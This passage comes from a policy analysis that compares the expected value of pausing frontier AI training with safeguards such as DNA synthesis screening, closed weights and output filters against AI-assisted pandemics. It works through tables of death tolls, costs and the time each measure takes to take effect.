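If cheaper measures would remove most of the risk anyway, the benefit of a pause would be less than the full $12 billion. The experts estimated the effect of safeguards only for the influenza scenario, where DNA screening, closed weights and jailbreak defences together cut the added deaths from 950 a year to 100. With those safeguards in place, a pause could prevent at most 100 deaths a year, worth $1 billion. If the safeguards cut the 1,200 deaths by the same proportion, about 126 would remain, worth $1.3 billion.

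Both sums are upper limits because they assume that the pause removes all the remaining uplift. They also assume that an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the survey's minimum. The next table repeats the calculation for the influenza scenario with larger average death tolls.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Deaths AI adds a year, no protections | Deaths AI adds a year, with protections | Most a pause could then be worth a year |
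|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 950 | 100 | $1 billion |
| 2.5 million (Righetti's average) | about 24,000 | 2,500 | $25 billion |
| 10 million (his average if AI helps to find new viruses) | 95,000 | 10,000 | $100 billion |
| 90 million (ten times COVID-19) | 855,000 | 90,000 | $900 billion |

With the invented growth figure above, a two-year halt costs an average of $300 billion a year in lost output. A pause is then worth its cost only in the last row, and it breaks even when the average epidemic kills about 30 million people. Guerra points out in a RAND (2026) podcast that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people in under two years, so a death toll of that size is possible. But 30 million would have to be the average. For example, if human-caused epidemics killed either 100,000 or 90 million people, about one in three would have to kill 90 million.

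The answer also changes if the protections work less well than the experts assumed. Their estimates were for influenza, a known virus, and screening might do much less against a new design. If the protections removed only half of the added risk instead of nine-tenths, a pause would break even at an average of about 6 million deaths per epidemic, as would happen if one epidemic in every 14 or 15 killed 90 million people. The case for a pause is strongest under these assumptions, but it depends on how deadly an AI-designed pathogen would be and how often the other defences would miss it, and nobody has measured either.

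Deaths from delayed medicine count against a pause. If the next models would prevent even one in a thousand deaths worldwide, each year of delay would lead to 62,000 deaths. Valued at $10 million each, that is a cost of $620 billion, more than the first three rows of the table combined. At one death in 100,000, the cost is $6 billion and hardly affects the result. The economic damage of an epidemic makes less difference. The estimated $13.8 trillion of output lost to COVID-19 by 2024 is about 15% of the value of its 9 million deaths, also at $10 million each.

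No major economy has the full set of protections yet, so the column without them is closer to the present world. If governments never introduced them, a pause could be worth up to ten times as much as the last column shows. But the same governments would have to enact the pause. Panjabi notes that the White House accord leading AI companies signed in 2026 is voluntary and largely leaves them to decide when a risk is serious enough to act. The American government has not yet required every DNA company to check its orders, which would cost a few pounds an order, so it is unlikely to halt its most valuable industry before it does that.

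### The measures side by side

The costs and dates below come from several countries and are not all for the same thing, so the table is only a guide to orders of magnitude. The closed-weights rule is the one the forecasters included among their protections.

| Measure | Users it stops | Works against open-weight models? | Cost | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on frontier training | Mainly those who need abilities that no model has yet, such as teams seeking new pathogens | Only if their developers join, or depend on copying the leaders | Unknown; $200–400 billion a year on the invented growth figure, plus delayed medicine | Needs a law and probably a treaty; no effect on existing models |
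| Output filters | Novices using hosted models | No | Close to 5% of the cost of running some models, plus blocked research | Months; several developers already have them |
| Managed access | People without credentials, but not approved insiders | No | Vetting staff and some lost privacy; no published total | Already running at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Closed-weights rule | Users who would otherwise download the most capable models | Yes for future models, no for those already public | Loss of open models for research | Needs laws in several countries, including China |
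| DNA synthesis screening | People who need to order DNA and have no laboratory or record to show | Yes | Roughly £1–4 per gene-length order | October 2027 for buyers with US federal funding; 2028 at the earliest for a wider US law |
| Shared monitoring and warnings | People who leave traces with several companies | Partly, through their purchases | No published estimate | Years |
| Public-health defence | Nobody directly, though it limits every epidemic and may deter some attackers | Yes | £165 million for the UK's AI biosecurity initiative; £1 billion for its new centre | Uncertain for the lab's first tools; 2033–34 for the centre |
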